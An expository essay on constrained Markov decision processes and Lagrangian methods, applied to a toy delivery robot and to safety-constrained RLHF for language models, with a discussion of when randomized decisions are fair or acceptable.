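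A short argument bounds the loss in general. Let π* be the original constrained optimum and π_β the penalized one. Since π* is also feasible in the penalized problem, it can't score higher there than π_β, so

R(π*) − R(π_β) ≤ β KL(π*‖π₀).

For the three roads, the bound is 0.41 at temperature 1, and the actual loss is 0.16. At temperature 0.1, the loss is about 0.00002.

However, a low temperature makes the policy very sensitive to the price. Requirements from 0.81 to 0.99 correspond to prices from 15.3 to 44.7 at temperature 1, but from 29.85 to 30.15 at temperature 0.01. At the lower temperature, a price of 29.9 makes the robot take the fast road 88% of the time and fail in almost 18% of trips. As the temperature approaches zero, the original tie returns.

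### Does the last policy converge?

Without the penalty, the robot's probability q and the constraint's Lagrange multiplier circle the solution forever as they adjust to each other. At temperature 1, the penalty pulls q towards one half. If q and the multiplier change continuously, they then converge to q = 1/2 and a multiplier of 30. With large discrete steps, they may still fail to converge.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, proved convergence for discounted problems with many states. They add an entropy bonus for the policy and a quadratic term for the price, both with weight τ:

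L_τ(π,λ) = L(π,λ) + τ ( H(π) + λ²/2 ).

H is the discounted entropy of the agent's choices. The regularized objective has a unique saddle point, where changing only the policy or only the Lagrange multiplier brings no improvement. The algorithm updates both at the same speed, and the number of steps needed for the last policy to come within ε of the optimum in reward and constraint grows roughly as 1/ε⁶. The weight τ has to shrink in proportion to ε². The bound depends on the number of actions only through its logarithm and doesn't grow with the number of states.

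The quadratic term leaves a small violation whenever the multiplier λ is positive, because λ stops changing when the expected cost exceeds its limit by τλ. In the two-road problem, with τ = 0.001 and λ near 30, the robot fails in 13% of trips instead of 10%. Ding and colleagues show that training against a slightly stricter limit removes the violation.

Their second method replaces regularization with an optimistic update, which adjusts each side using a prediction of the other's next value. The distance to the optimum shrinks by a constant factor per step, which is much faster than with the first method, but the factor depends on the problem and may be close to 1. The proof also assumes that runs can start in any state and that all optimal policies have the same visit frequency for each state. In a small simulation by Ding and colleagues, the entropy method damped the oscillation and ended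 with slightly less reward than the optimistic method. An ordinary primal-dual method kept oscillating, and its last policy violated the constraint.

*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) proves last-iterate convergence of a similar regularized scheme for any number of constraints, assuming exact knowledge of each policy's value. The paper also bounds how far the last policy violates the original constraints, not only the regularized ones.

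### Language models with a reward and a cost

A language model is also a randomized policy. Its state is the user's prompt, its action is a complete answer, and it samples the answer piece by piece. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. Training then increases the predicted reward, while a KL penalty keeps the language model close to its earlier version. The penalty is mainly meant to protect the quality of the text, but it also makes the optimal policy unique for each value of the Lagrange multiplier.

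Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) added a constraint on harmfulness in *Safe RLHF*. Their annotators ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and a second model learned to assign positive costs to harmful answers and negative costs to harmless ones. They first required every answer to have a cost of at most zero. Since reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, they limited the average cost instead and adjusted a Lagrange multiplier during training. Over three rounds with Alpaca-7B, a small open model, the share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The constraint doesn't account for the whole drop, because the later rounds also added prompts from people who had tried to provoke harmful answers.

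They also trained with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Training with the extreme weights sacrificed either helpfulness or harmlessness, and the weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable multiplier. By the formula above, a fixed weight equal to the final multiplier would have the same optimal policy, so the comparison shows only that the right weight is hard to guess.

Huang and colleagues use the formula to compute the Lagrange multiplier, the weight on the safety constraint, before training. The dual function depends only on the reward and cost of the reference model's answers, so they collect these once, minimize the function, and train the language model a single time with the resulting multiplier. For Alpaca-7B, they used 1,000 prompts with 128 answers each. They trained models with the multipliers for eight safety margins, and the measured improvements were close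 to the predicted ones. About 600 prompts were enough for a stable multiplier, but with fewer than 100 answers per prompt it was too high, especially for strict margins. A small sample probably contains too few of the very safe answers that a strict margin requires, which raises the computed multiplier.

This approach assumes that training reaches the policy in the formula, which a neural network may not do. An iterative method can correct the constraint's multiplier during training, but the method may oscillate. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) applies optimistic updates to this problem, citing 2018 work by Daskalakis and Panageas on the rotation that keeps ordinary updates from converging. If the method can set every answer's probability directly, the last policy converges to the optimum at a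 constant rate. For a neural network, the proof guarantees only that the last policy gets within a distance of the optimum that depends on the estimation errors.

Their toy problem resembles the two-action test by Lu and colleagues. The rewarded answer is limited to a probability of at most 0.3. The reference already gives it 0.3, so the reference is the optimum. With the same large step size, the ordinary method oscillated, while the optimistic one converged.

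They then trained Alpaca-7B with deliberately large steps, applying the optimistic correction only to the multiplier, whose update used twice the current gradient minus the previous one. The optimistic version met the safety constraint and scored higher on both reward and safety than the ordinary version. This is evidence that the correction tolerates large steps, but it doesn't show how much the correction would improve a well-tuned ordinary method.

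### Testing the average before release

A model that meets a cost limit on the training prompts can exceed it on new ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a margin and a test. During training, the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation must stay within the limit. The algorithm then uses held-out prompts to compute an upper confidence bound on the average cost, and returns no model if the bound exceeds the limit. The probability of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit is at most δ, which the designer chooses.

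With δ = 0.1 and a model of 1.5 billion parameters, none of 30 trials returned an unsafe model. If the true failure probability were 0.1, all 30 trials would succeed about 4% of the time, so the result fits the guarantee. A second experiment used a larger model and five limits on the average cost, from 0 down to −12, with one training run per method at each limit. The paper's method met all five limits, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

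The guarantee holds only if users send the same mix of prompts as in the test and the cost model's scores are correct. It covers only the average cost, so individual answers can still be harmful.

### Safe answers that offset unsafe ones

In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this last problem "safety compensation". In their example, a model gives one answer to each of two prompts, with costs of −10 and 5. When the prompts are equally common, the average cost is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero even though the second answer is unsafe. The average stays within the limit until the second prompt makes up more than two thirds of the traffic.

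Part of the problem is that costs can be negative, so an answer that is safer than necessary earns credit that can offset an unsafe one. A designer could remove this credit by scoring every safe answer 0 and every unsafe one 1, which turns the constraint into a limit on the share of unsafe answers. But any average over prompts still allows unsafe answers to be concentrated on particular prompts, just as the robot could always take the fast road from its first depot when it had a second, perfectly safe one. Training will favour unsafe answers where they add the most reward per unit of cost. This may happen on dangerous requests, because annotators who judge only helpfulness can prefer a detailed answer to a refusal.

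Peng and colleagues replace the cost C with max(C, 0), so that safe answers no longer offset unsafe ones, and raise the penalty as long as violations continue, up to a cap. They compared this method with Safe RLHF, using published weights for Alpaca-7B and their own Safe RLHF training of Llama3.2-3B. An answer counted as safe if its cost model score was at most zero.

| Model and method | Average cost | Safe by the cost model | Safe by GPT-4's judgement |
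|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B, rectified cost | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama3.2-3B, rectified cost | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

The average cost of the Safe RLHF version of Alpaca-7B is far below the limit, yet the same cost model classifies more than 9% of its answers as unsafe. Training with the rectified cost reduces this share without reducing average reward. GPT-4 judged far fewer answers safe for every model, though partly on different prompts, so the percentages depend heavily on the judge.

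The average of max(C, 0) is zero only if every answer is safe. With a KL penalty, no finite weight on violations can achieve this, because the optimal policy keeps some probability on every answer that the reference can give. For instance, the two-road robot still takes the fast road in 0.25% of trips when the weight on violations is 60 and the temperature is 1. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also penalizes violations, but with a fixed penalty instead of a learned multiplier.

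### Greedy decoding and the best of several answers

The constraint applies to answers that the model samples. Many applications instead use greedy decoding, which makes the policy deterministic by always choosing the most probable next token. If the two-road robot must succeed with probability 0.85, it should take the fast road with probability 0.75. At temperature 1, a Lagrange multiplier of 24.5 produces this policy. The greedy version always takes the fast road and succeeds with probability only 0.80. If the required probability is 0.95, the greedy version always takes the slow road, which meets the requirement but lowers the expected reward from 5.5 to 4.

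Making the sampling less random has a similar but milder effect. If the robot squares its two probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, the probability of taking the fast road rises from 0.75 to 0.90 and the success probability falls to 0.82.

Dai and colleagues plotted reward against cost for greedily decoded answers, although their constraint concerns sampled answers. Most of the plotted answers were harmless after three rounds, so greedy decoding caused no visible problem there. But the plots can't show whether the sampled answers met the constraint.

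The choice of decoding also matters for methods that leave the language model unchanged. The 2026 paper on Lagrangian reward augmentation finds a Lagrange multiplier by bisection on a small set of prompts and uses the adjusted reward to choose among answers. In the best-performing version, the language model writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest adjusted reward. According to the abstract, this version performs nearly as well as methods that retrain the model. According to the paper, the multiplier keeps its exact meaning in this version but is only a heuristic for methods that steer the text piece by piece.

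The two-road problem shows that the exact meaning doesn't carry over to best-of-N either. For a required success probability of 0.85, the correct Lagrange multiplier is 24.5, and the fast road then has the higher adjusted reward (reward plus the multiplier times success probability). If the robot draws four roads from a reference policy that picks each road with equal probability, and takes the best, it takes the slow road only when all four draws are slow. The fast road's probability is then 15/16 instead of 0.75, and the success probability is 0.81. Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the roads, so any multiplier below 30 gives the same result. Drawing many roads and returning one at random, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of adjusted reward over temperature, would come closer to the formula.

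## Whether decisions by coin flip are acceptable

Flipping a fair coin raises the two-road robot's average value from 4 to 7 and still meets the required success probability of 0.90, but many engineers would refuse to build a robot that decides this way. In the post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári shows how much reward can be lost by banning randomization, but concedes that randomization is often "just too hard to sell". If a website randomly chooses what each visitor sees, people will ask who is accountable for the result, whether anyone can reproduce it, and how to explain it. Szepesvári expects the same questions about self-driving cars.

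### Objections to a random choice

Reproducibility matters most to the people who test and repair the robot. An engineer investigating a crash wants to run the software again on the same inputs and see the same action, but a robot that samples its actions may do something else. Tests can also miss rare actions. If a policy takes some action with probability 0.01, that action has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 test runs.

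Decisions made by coin flip are also hard to explain. If a customer asks why the robot took the fast road, the owner can explain why the policy gives that road a probability of one half, but can't point to anything about that trip that favoured it. The owner may also be tempted to blame the coin, despite having chosen to use one and set its odds.

These objections are stronger when more is at stake. Websites routinely show visitors random versions of a page to find out which works better, and few people mind, so Szepesvári's website example supports the objections less than the car example does.

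McMahan argues for deterministic policies with the example of a car that randomly changes lanes or runs out of fuel. The lane changes are a problem because other drivers need to predict what the car will do. An MDP treats those drivers as part of the environment, with fixed probabilities of braking or making way. If random lane changes make them drive differently, these probabilities are wrong, and so is the calculated risk. But running out of fuel has little to do with randomizing the policy, because a limit on average fuel use allows some trips to need more than a full tank even under a deterministic policy.

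McMahan also says that deterministic policies help agents coordinate. Suppose two robots arrive at opposite ends of a bridge that only one can cross at a time. If each tosses its own fair coin to decide whether to go, both go in a quarter of cases and both wait in another quarter. A fixed rule that the northern robot goes first avoids this. So does a single coin toss that both robots can see, which also gives each robot an equal chance of going first.

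### The person on the unsafe road

A person whom the robot injures on the fast road has a more serious complaint. The owner promised a success probability of 0.90, but it was 0.80 once the coin flip selected the fast road, and a perfectly safe road was open.

The owner can reply that this person faced a risk of 0.10 before the toss, the same as everyone else. A single road with a success probability of 0.90 would have exposed them to the same risk, and the safe road would have been open then too. But with the single road, nobody has information at departure that puts the risk above 0.10. After the coin toss, the robot's software has a result that puts the risk higher, and the robot sets off anyway. Whether the coin toss is acceptable therefore depends partly on whether the promise covers the risk before the toss or the risk at departure.

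Banning randomization wouldn't remove this complaint. If half the trips start from a second depot with only a safe road, the robot can meet the requirement of 0.90 by always taking the fast road from the first depot. This policy is deterministic, but everyone served from the first depot faces a risk of 0.20 on every trip. The injured person's objection is to limiting only an average, which allows high risk on some trips with or without a coin flip. The deliberate violations that Schmid and colleagues warn about also arise because the limit applies to an average.

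### Lotteries between people with equal claims

In other situations, people object when there is no lottery. If two patients need the same kidney equally and have waited equally long, many people think the hospital should draw lots.

This judgement conflicts with expected utility theory. Piller recounts in *Treating Broome Fairly* how Peter Diamond used it in 1967 against John Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism, which assumes that society's choices maximize an expected utility. Under this assumption, if it is equally good for either patient to get the kidney, every lottery between them is as good as giving it to one of them outright. Diamond held that the lottery is better because it is fair. Someone who agrees ranks a mixture above both of its parts, as the two-road owner does, and so violates the independence axiom.

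A defender of expected utility can reply that we should describe the outcomes more fully. Receiving a kidney after a fair draw is then a different outcome from receiving it without one, and can have a higher utility. This makes the preference consistent with the axiom, but the utility depends on how the hospital decided as well as on who got the kidney.

The philosopher John Broome tried to explain why the lottery is fair. In his theory, a person has a claim to a good if others owe it to them, for instance because of need or a debt of gratitude, and fairness requires treating equal claims equally. Piller stresses that this theory has a surprising consequence, since perfect fairness would mean giving the kidney to nobody. A lottery is only second best because just one patient gets the kidney, but it is fairer than choosing one outright because both have the same chance. The hospital should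 hold the lottery because the benefit of using the kidney outweighs the remaining unfairness.

Broome's argument only partly supports the two-road owner's use of a coin. In Broome's example there is only one kidney, whereas every trip can use the slow road. The owner can treat all customers equally by always using the slow road, which is also the safest choice, so fairness gives no reason to prefer the coin to that policy. Fairness does give a reason to prefer the coin to always sending some customers' parcels by the fast road and others' by the slow one.

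### Randomizing when a model ranks the candidates

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, apply Broome's theory to software that ranks applicants for jobs, medical treatment or welfare benefits. The k available places usually go to the k applicants with the highest scores. Jain, Creel and Wilson argue that people with stronger claims should have a better chance, but that everyone with a claim should have some chance. A lottery with chances proportional to the strength of the claims meets both conditions.

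Suppose two patients need the same kidney, and the strength of each patient's claim is their probability of surviving with it, 0.51 for the first and 0.49 for the second. Choosing the first patient gives a survival probability of 0.51, while the weighted lottery gives 0.51² + 0.49² = 0.5002. Losing 0.0098 seems reasonable to give the second patient a chance. If the probabilities are instead 0.99 and 0.01, the loss is still 0.99 − (0.99² + 0.01²) = 0.0098, yet it would seem terrible if the second patient won. Brad Hooker raised this kind of objection to Broome with the example of one person who will die without a medicine and another who will only lose a finger. The average loss is the same in both kidney cases, so the objection must be to how bad the unlucky result would be.

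Jain and colleagues respond with a partial lottery. In one version, half the places go directly to the candidates with the strongest claims, and a weighted lottery fills the rest from the next k candidates, where k is the total number of places. If there are places for a quarter of the candidates, the top 12.5% are certain of a place and the next 25% enter the lottery.

Lotteries can also make it less likely that the same people are rejected by every decision-maker. Over 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same supplier of hiring software, so the same people may be turned down everywhere. Suppose three employers each interview a quarter of the same applicants. If all three use one ranking, 75% of applicants get no interview. With three separate equal-chance lotteries, only 0.75³, or about 42%, get none. In one case that Jain and colleagues simulated, using partial lotteries gave up 2% of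 expected utility but reduced the share of people rejected by everyone by more than 20%, as long as there were at least three decision-makers.

The scores are also uncertain. Jain and colleagues tested this with Swiss records of 78,294 unemployed people, 44% of whom stayed out of work for at least a year. The task was to give a quarter of the people places on support programmes, reaching as many of the long-term unemployed as possible. They trained 11 versions of each model on different random halves of the training data. Anyone selected by all 11 versions got a place. A lottery allocated the remaining places, weighting each person by the share of versions that had selected them.

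| Model | Places decided by lottery | Long-term unemployed among those chosen, with lottery | The same, choosing the highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 14% | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Random forest | 32% | 64.1% | 64.3% |
| Decision tree | 74% | 61.5% | 62.9% |

Jain and colleagues suggest that a lottery may not really reduce utility when claims are uncertain. These results support the weaker conclusion that the reduction is very small. The lottery did slightly worse with every model, but a loss of 0.2 percentage points is about a hundredth of the model's advantage over picking people at random, which is about 20 points.

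They don't recommend lotteries everywhere. A criminal court has to decide whether each defendant is guilty, which doesn't depend on how the defendant compares with others, so a random verdict would be unfair. They also don't accept the inconsistency of human judges as a substitute for a lottery, because social biases concentrate the bad decisions on marginalized groups. In *Dealing With Randomness*, Osterloh and Frey defend "controlled random decisions" in management. They argue that these decisions give outsiders and new ideas a chance and counter corruption, but they insist that candidates be carefully selected before the draw.

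### Opponents and unknown risks

A random choice also protects against an opponent, such as the thief who learns the robot's schedule. Suppose the thief takes 9 by catching the robot on the fast road and 3 by catching it on the slow road, and ignore all other differences between the roads. A thief who can predict the robot's choice takes at least 3 every day. If the robot takes the fast road with probability 1/4, the thief expects 9 × 1/4 = 2.25 from waiting there and 3 × 3/4 = 2.25 from waiting on the slow road. Randomizing therefore reduces the robot's expected daily loss from at least 3 to 2.25, whichever road the thief chooses.

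Where thieves wait for a robot, its unpredictability is a reason for deciding by coin flip rather than an objection to it. The same owner may well want predictable robots where they share a bridge.

Randomizing can also hedge against a model that may be wrong. Suppose the owner has two maps and has no idea which is right. According to one, the eastern road fails with probability 0.2 and the western road never fails. The other map reverses these probabilities. Choosing either road outright could carry a failure probability of 0.2, but choosing by a fair coin flip gives 0.1 under both maps.

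This hedge helps only an owner who does not assign probabilities to the two maps and judges each policy by its worst case. An owner who considers the maps equally likely already expects a failure probability of 0.1 on either road, so tossing a coin does not reduce it. The hedge also works only before the toss, since afterwards the robot is on a single road whose failure probability may be 0.2.

Many people seem to dislike unknown odds even on reflection. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2023) reports laboratory experiments in which subjects did not fully understand such choices. When the experimenters clarified the problem further, the subjects' choices moved towards those that theories of ambiguity aversion predict. Kuzmics and colleagues take this as support for the view that people find ambiguity aversion reasonable. This doesn't imply that people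 would accept a coin toss by a machine that could injure them.

### Random choices in statistics and medicine

Statisticians rarely use randomized tests because two laboratories with the same data can report opposite conclusions. In the ten-toss example, this could happen if both saw eight heads, and nothing in the data would explain the difference.

Medical researchers insist on randomization. A standard trial assigns each patient to the new treatment or the control with fixed probabilities, regardless of how earlier patients fared. This makes the two groups comparable and protects the result against changes over time. But in a trial with equal groups, half the patients get the worse treatment. Response-adaptive trials reduce this number by using the results so far to decide how to assign the next patient.

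*Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* models a response-adaptive trial as a constrained MDP. The state records how many patients have had each treatment and how many of them did well. The action is the probability of giving the next patient the control, which must stay between 0.05 and 0.95. The objective is the expected number of successes, initially assuming that all success rates are equally likely for both treatments. In the main version, constraints limit the average probability that the final test finds a difference when there is none and set a minimum for the average power. A second version instead limits the error in the estimated difference between the treatments to slightly more than that of a trial with equal randomization.

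| Design | Expected successes, 75 patients | Expected successes, 200 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Equal randomization | 37.5 | 100 |
| Constrained MDP, limit on estimation error | 41.3 | 113 |
| Earlier adaptive method | 45.3 | 122 |
| Constrained MDP, limits on the test | 46.9 | 128 |
| Better treatment known in advance | 50 | 133 |

The first and last rows follow from the assumption about success rates, because it makes the average rate 1/2 and the average of the better rate 2/3. With 200 patients, the version with limits on the test gains 28 of the 33 successes that perfect knowledge would add. However, it estimates the treatment effect less accurately than the earlier adaptive method.

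The paper also tests deterministic versions, in which the probability can be 0 or 1. With limits on the test, the deterministic version helps more patients and controls the error rates, but its estimates are more biased and less accurate. With a limit on estimation error, the two versions perform about equally. The randomized version is still preferable, according to the paper, because it reduces selection bias. For example, a doctor who can work out the next assignment might hold back a very sick patient until the preferred treatment comes up.

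These trials are a weaker precedent for the two-road coin than they seem. The two constraints on the test require very little randomness. The theorem on the number of random choices implies that some optimal policy uses one of the two extreme probabilities, 0.05 or 0.95, in all but at most two states. Most of the randomness comes from the designers' decision to keep every probability between these values. Medical researchers randomize to get trustworthy information that will help later patients, and trial patients normally consent to it. The robot's coin produces no such information, and the robot's customers may not know about it. Adaptive randomization is disputed even in medicine. The paper notes that 2019 guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration encouraged researchers to consider it among other designs but also described the controversies about it.

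### Seeds, public draws and shares

Software usually makes random choices using pseudorandom numbers, which it computes from a starting value called the seed. The same seed always produces the same numbers, so if the robot logs its seed, the trip number and its observations, an engineer can replay any trip exactly. A tester can also force the software to take each branch instead of waiting for a rare one to occur. Szepesvári accepts that carefully controlled pseudorandom numbers help with reproducibility, but says that accountability and explanation remain a problem.

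The operator can be held more accountable by committing to a seed in advance. Suppose an operator who profits from fast trips secretly tosses once more whenever the coin selects the slow road. This raises the share of fast trips from 50% to 75% and the failure probability from 0.10 to 0.15, though the record of any single trip looks normal. To rule this out, the operator can publish a fingerprint of the seed before the trips, using a function that is practically impossible to reverse, so that a thief who sees only the fingerprint still can't predict the road. Once the operator reveals the seed after the trips, anyone can check that it matches the fingerprint and that the robot followed the draws.

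The operator could try many seeds in private and commit to a convenient one. To prevent this, the operator publishes the fingerprint and then combines the secret seed with a publicly drawn number that nobody controls, such as the result of a national lottery. For a single decision about a kidney, the hospital can draw lots in front of witnesses.

These measures show that the coin flip wasn't rigged, but an injured customer may want to know why the robot flipped a coin in the first place. To answer, the owner has to defend the 0.90 requirement and the odds that follow from it.

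When there are many similar cases, the owner can use fixed shares instead of a coin. In its pavement management system of the early 1980s, Arizona treated the policy's probabilities as shares of road miles. If such a policy calls for resurfacing roads in a certain condition with probability 0.3, and 1,000 miles are in that condition, the engineers resurface 300 of them. The plan is reproducible, and the engineers can justify the choice of each mile, for example by picking the busiest roads. But the model treats all miles in the same condition as interchangeable. If busy roads wear out faster, choosing them changes the averages that the policy was supposed to achieve, whereas a random selection would not.

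Fixed shares also work for a fleet of robots if the robots rotate so that the same customers don't always bear the risk. An owner with only one trip to make can't use fixed shares.

### Limits for each person and each trip

Seeds and shares don't help someone who objects to being on the unsafe road. To address that objection, the owner has to change the constraint. The example with two depots shows what the owner would give up under different constraints.

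| Where the success probability of 0.90 must hold | Best policy at the first depot | Average value of a trip from there |
|---|---|---|
| On average over all trips | always the fast road | 10 |
| For each depot's trips | fair coin | 7 |
| For each trip when the robot departs | always the slow road | 4 |

The owner might adopt the second constraint to stop the first depot's customers from bearing twice the permitted risk. Protecting these customers makes a coin flip necessary, although a deterministic policy was optimal before. The third constraint addresses the complaint of the person on the unsafe road and makes the coin flip useless, but adds another 3 to the cost per trip.

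McMahan considers even stricter constraints for costs such as fuel. An almost-sure constraint requires the total cost of every possible run to stay within the budget, and an anytime constraint requires the running total to stay within it at every step. These differ when an agent can recover part of a cost. Suppose a car with a 50-litre tank needs 60 litres to reach a pump, where it can take on 20. Its net use of 40 litres satisfies the almost-sure constraint, but the anytime constraint rules the trip out because the car would run out of fuel before reaching the pump.

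How much a stricter constraint reduces value depends on the alternatives. If the first depot also has a third road with a success probability of 0.90 and a value of 6, the robot can take it on every trip and meet the limit at departure. The owner then loses 1 in value per trip compared with using the coin, rather than the 3 lost without the third road.
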